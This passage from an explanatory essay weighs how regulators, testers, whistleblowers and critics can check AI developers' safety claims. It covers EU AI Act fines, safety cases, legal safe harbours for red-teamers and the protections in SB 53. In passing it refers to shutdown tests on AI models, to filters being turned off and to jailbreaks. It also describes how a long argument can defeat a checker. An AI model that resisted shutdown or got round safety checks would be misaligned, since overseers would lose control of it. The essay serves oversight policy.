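The European Union's AI Act puts more of the burden on the developer before any dispute begins. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine those providers in August 2026. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

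Under that chapter, a developer of one of the most capable models gives the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and how much safety margin the developer has allowed. The report must also describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Anthropic could have met this requirement for its "very low" rating for automated research, and shown critics exactly what to look for, with a sentence such as "we would withdraw this rating if two of the 16 employees thought the model could replace a junior researcher".

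Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and couldn't find anyone suitable. Few auditors are available, so the second exception could become common. The public may get only a summary of the report, so the AI Office will have to do most of the checking.

The table compares the largest fines, assuming the same 5% chance of a check and 50% chance of detection.

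| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Largest fine | Gain it deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC substantiation | In force | Usually none for a first offence | None through fines |
| California SB 53, as enacted | In force | $1 million per violation | $25,000 |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | $25,000, then $75,000 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $7.5 million for a company with turnover of $10 billion |

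The Act's fines cover incorrect or misleading information given to the Commission as well as failures to meet the safety duties. They are much larger than the American fines, but even the EU maximum in this example is less than the $400 million needed to deter a lie worth $10 million.

### Safety cases, and how a long argument can defeat a checker

Such a justification resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer has to state the main claim, divide it into smaller claims and give evidence for each. If a regulator requires a safety case for approval and the argument fails, the developer can't proceed, and nobody has to prove that the system is dangerous. Britain adopted safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

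In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument an AI developer could make for a model's safety. The developer could argue that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it from causing one, that it is trustworthy although capable of harm, or, for very advanced systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first is the easiest to test, but developers can use it less often as models become more capable.

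Safety cases can also produce false confidence. An RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, soon after its operators had accepted a safety case for the type. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that people had treated the safety case as paperwork, assuming the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. The contractor had left open about 40% of the hazards it identified and didn't make this clear when it handed over the work.

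A developer can protect itself almost as well by lengthening an argument as by strengthening it, because a long argument can take a lot of work to refute even when a single error would invalidate it. Suppose an argument has 100 essential steps, one of them is wrong, and an expert needs ten hours to check each step. An expert with 100 hours can check only ten steps, which gives a 10% chance of reaching the error. If the argument had only 20 steps, the chance would be 50%. With the other figures unchanged, the penalty needed to deter a $10 million lie would be $2 billion for the long argument and $400 million for the short one.

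Regulators could limit the length of the main argument and have developers put supporting material in appendices. They could also require developers to identify the steps on which the conclusion depends most, and fund a separate team to write the case against it. A page limit alone would tempt developers to leave out assumptions, and some systems need long arguments. Anthropic's 60-page argument about misalignment would probably be easier to attack at 20 pages, but it wouldn't necessarily be better.

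### Testing without fear of a lawsuit

Independent researchers can make it more likely that a developer's claims are checked, at no cost to the government, but the developer can make this risky for them. Many companies' terms of service forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, and a researcher who breaks these terms may lose their account or face a legal claim. Suppose a test costs a researcher $5,000, the result is worth $8,000 to them, and there is a 2% chance of a lawsuit costing $500,000. The expected legal cost is $10,000, which outweighs the $3,000 the researcher would otherwise gain from the test.

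In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for people who test AI systems. A legal safe harbour would commit companies not to sue people who test in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. The researchers suggested that an independent body decide who qualified, so that companies couldn't reserve the protection for friendly testers. That October, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend that people testing AI systems for bias and other harms be exempt from the law against bypassing digital locks. It thought the testers' difficulties came mostly from the companies' control of accounts, which an exemption wouldn't change.

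The EU code includes a legal safe harbour for outside evaluators who are given access by signatories for monitoring after release. The evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data or endanger the public, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. The company can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days.

Companies worry that attackers will pose as researchers. Rules about data and disclosure help separate attackers from researchers, since someone who sells a jailbreak before reporting it has clearly broken the rules. A safe harbour doesn't give researchers more access, however. It would have made Palisade's shutdown tests safer to run, but it wouldn't have helped anyone find the setting that turned off Anthropic's filters.

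### Employees who already know

An employee may know that a claim is false without investigating. If outside checks reach 5% of false claims and employees independently report 30%, the chance of a check rises from 5% to 33.5%. The penalty needed to deter the $10 million lie then falls from $400 million to about $60 million.

SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem through it. In a lawsuit over retaliation, the employee must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action anyway. Dividing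 the burden of proof this way is sensible because the company holds the records of why it dismissed someone.

The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, though California's general whistleblower law may help others. Legislators removed contractors while amending the bill, so a contractor who noticed that Anthropic's filters were off would have had no protection under these provisions. The law also gives whistleblowers no share of any penalty, whereas the US securities regulator can pay them 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. Even 30% of a $1 million fine would be a poor reward for someone who might lose a career or valuable shares. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and under its paperwork they could lose their vested shares if they refused.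 It dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

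Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break an information policy while doing legitimate safety work. To judge between them, an outsider would need the messages, the policies and evidence of how OpenAI treated similar breaches by other staff.

If the dispute is about METR, SB 53's main protection may not apply. The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and colleagues with authority to deal with the problem, but it does not list outside evaluators such as METR. An employee who sends evidence of a catastrophic danger to the attorney general has more protection than one who sends it to an evaluator the company invited in. Legislators could extend this protection to reports made to evaluators who already have a duty of confidentiality to the company. This would expose some trade secrets to a few more people, but these evaluators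 are usually better able than a state lawyer to judge whether a technical warning is serious.

### Should people who warn of danger carry the same burden?

Some warnings deserve the same scrutiny as reassurances because they can do similar damage. The 80% ransomware figure came partly from people at a security company, and it could have led customers to buy defences they didn't need. If developers were the only ones who had to support their claims, rivals and campaigners could create a lot of work for them with allegations that took minutes to write. People who sent invented bug reports to curl burdened its volunteers in much the same way.

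Existing rules cover some of these cases. The FTC's rule would require a security company that used the 80% figure in its advertising to have evidence for it. SB 53's ban doesn't distinguish between understating and overstating catastrophic risk, so a developer that knowingly exaggerated its model's ability to help make biological weapons, perhaps to impress investors, could violate it.

The case for a lighter burden of proof on critics is that the developer usually holds the evidence. A campaigner can't produce monitoring logs, and an engineer who has seen one alarming transcript shouldn't have to establish how often the problem occurs before reporting it. A false warning may also do less harm, delaying a product by a few weeks, while a false reassurance could, in the worst case, contribute to thousands of deaths. But long delays can do serious harm too, and people may die if a safe AI system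 reaches hospitals a year late.

American defamation law already favors critics. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court ruled that public officials suing over criticism of their official conduct must prove that the critic knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. In 1967 the court extended this rule to public figures, which would probably include the largest AI companies. Carelessness alone therefore doesn't make a critic of these officials or companies liable, but it may make a developer liable under SB 53, which requires the developer's statement to be reasonable as well as sincere.

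The burden of proof should probably depend on what the person giving the warning wants. If they only want others to investigate, they should have to report accurately what they saw and separate it from what they infer, as AISI did in August. They should have to show more if they want to stop other people's work. On 12 November a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). American courts normally require a party seeking such an order to show that it is likely to win and that it would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair.

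The coalition will find that difficult while the companies hold most of the evidence. Legislators could divide the burden as SB 53 does for retaliation claims. The critic would first have to present credible evidence of a specific danger, such as a transcript or a failed test that others can repeat, rather than a bare prediction of catastrophe. The developer would then have to answer from its own records rather than merely assert that the risk is low, and a court could count a refusal against it.
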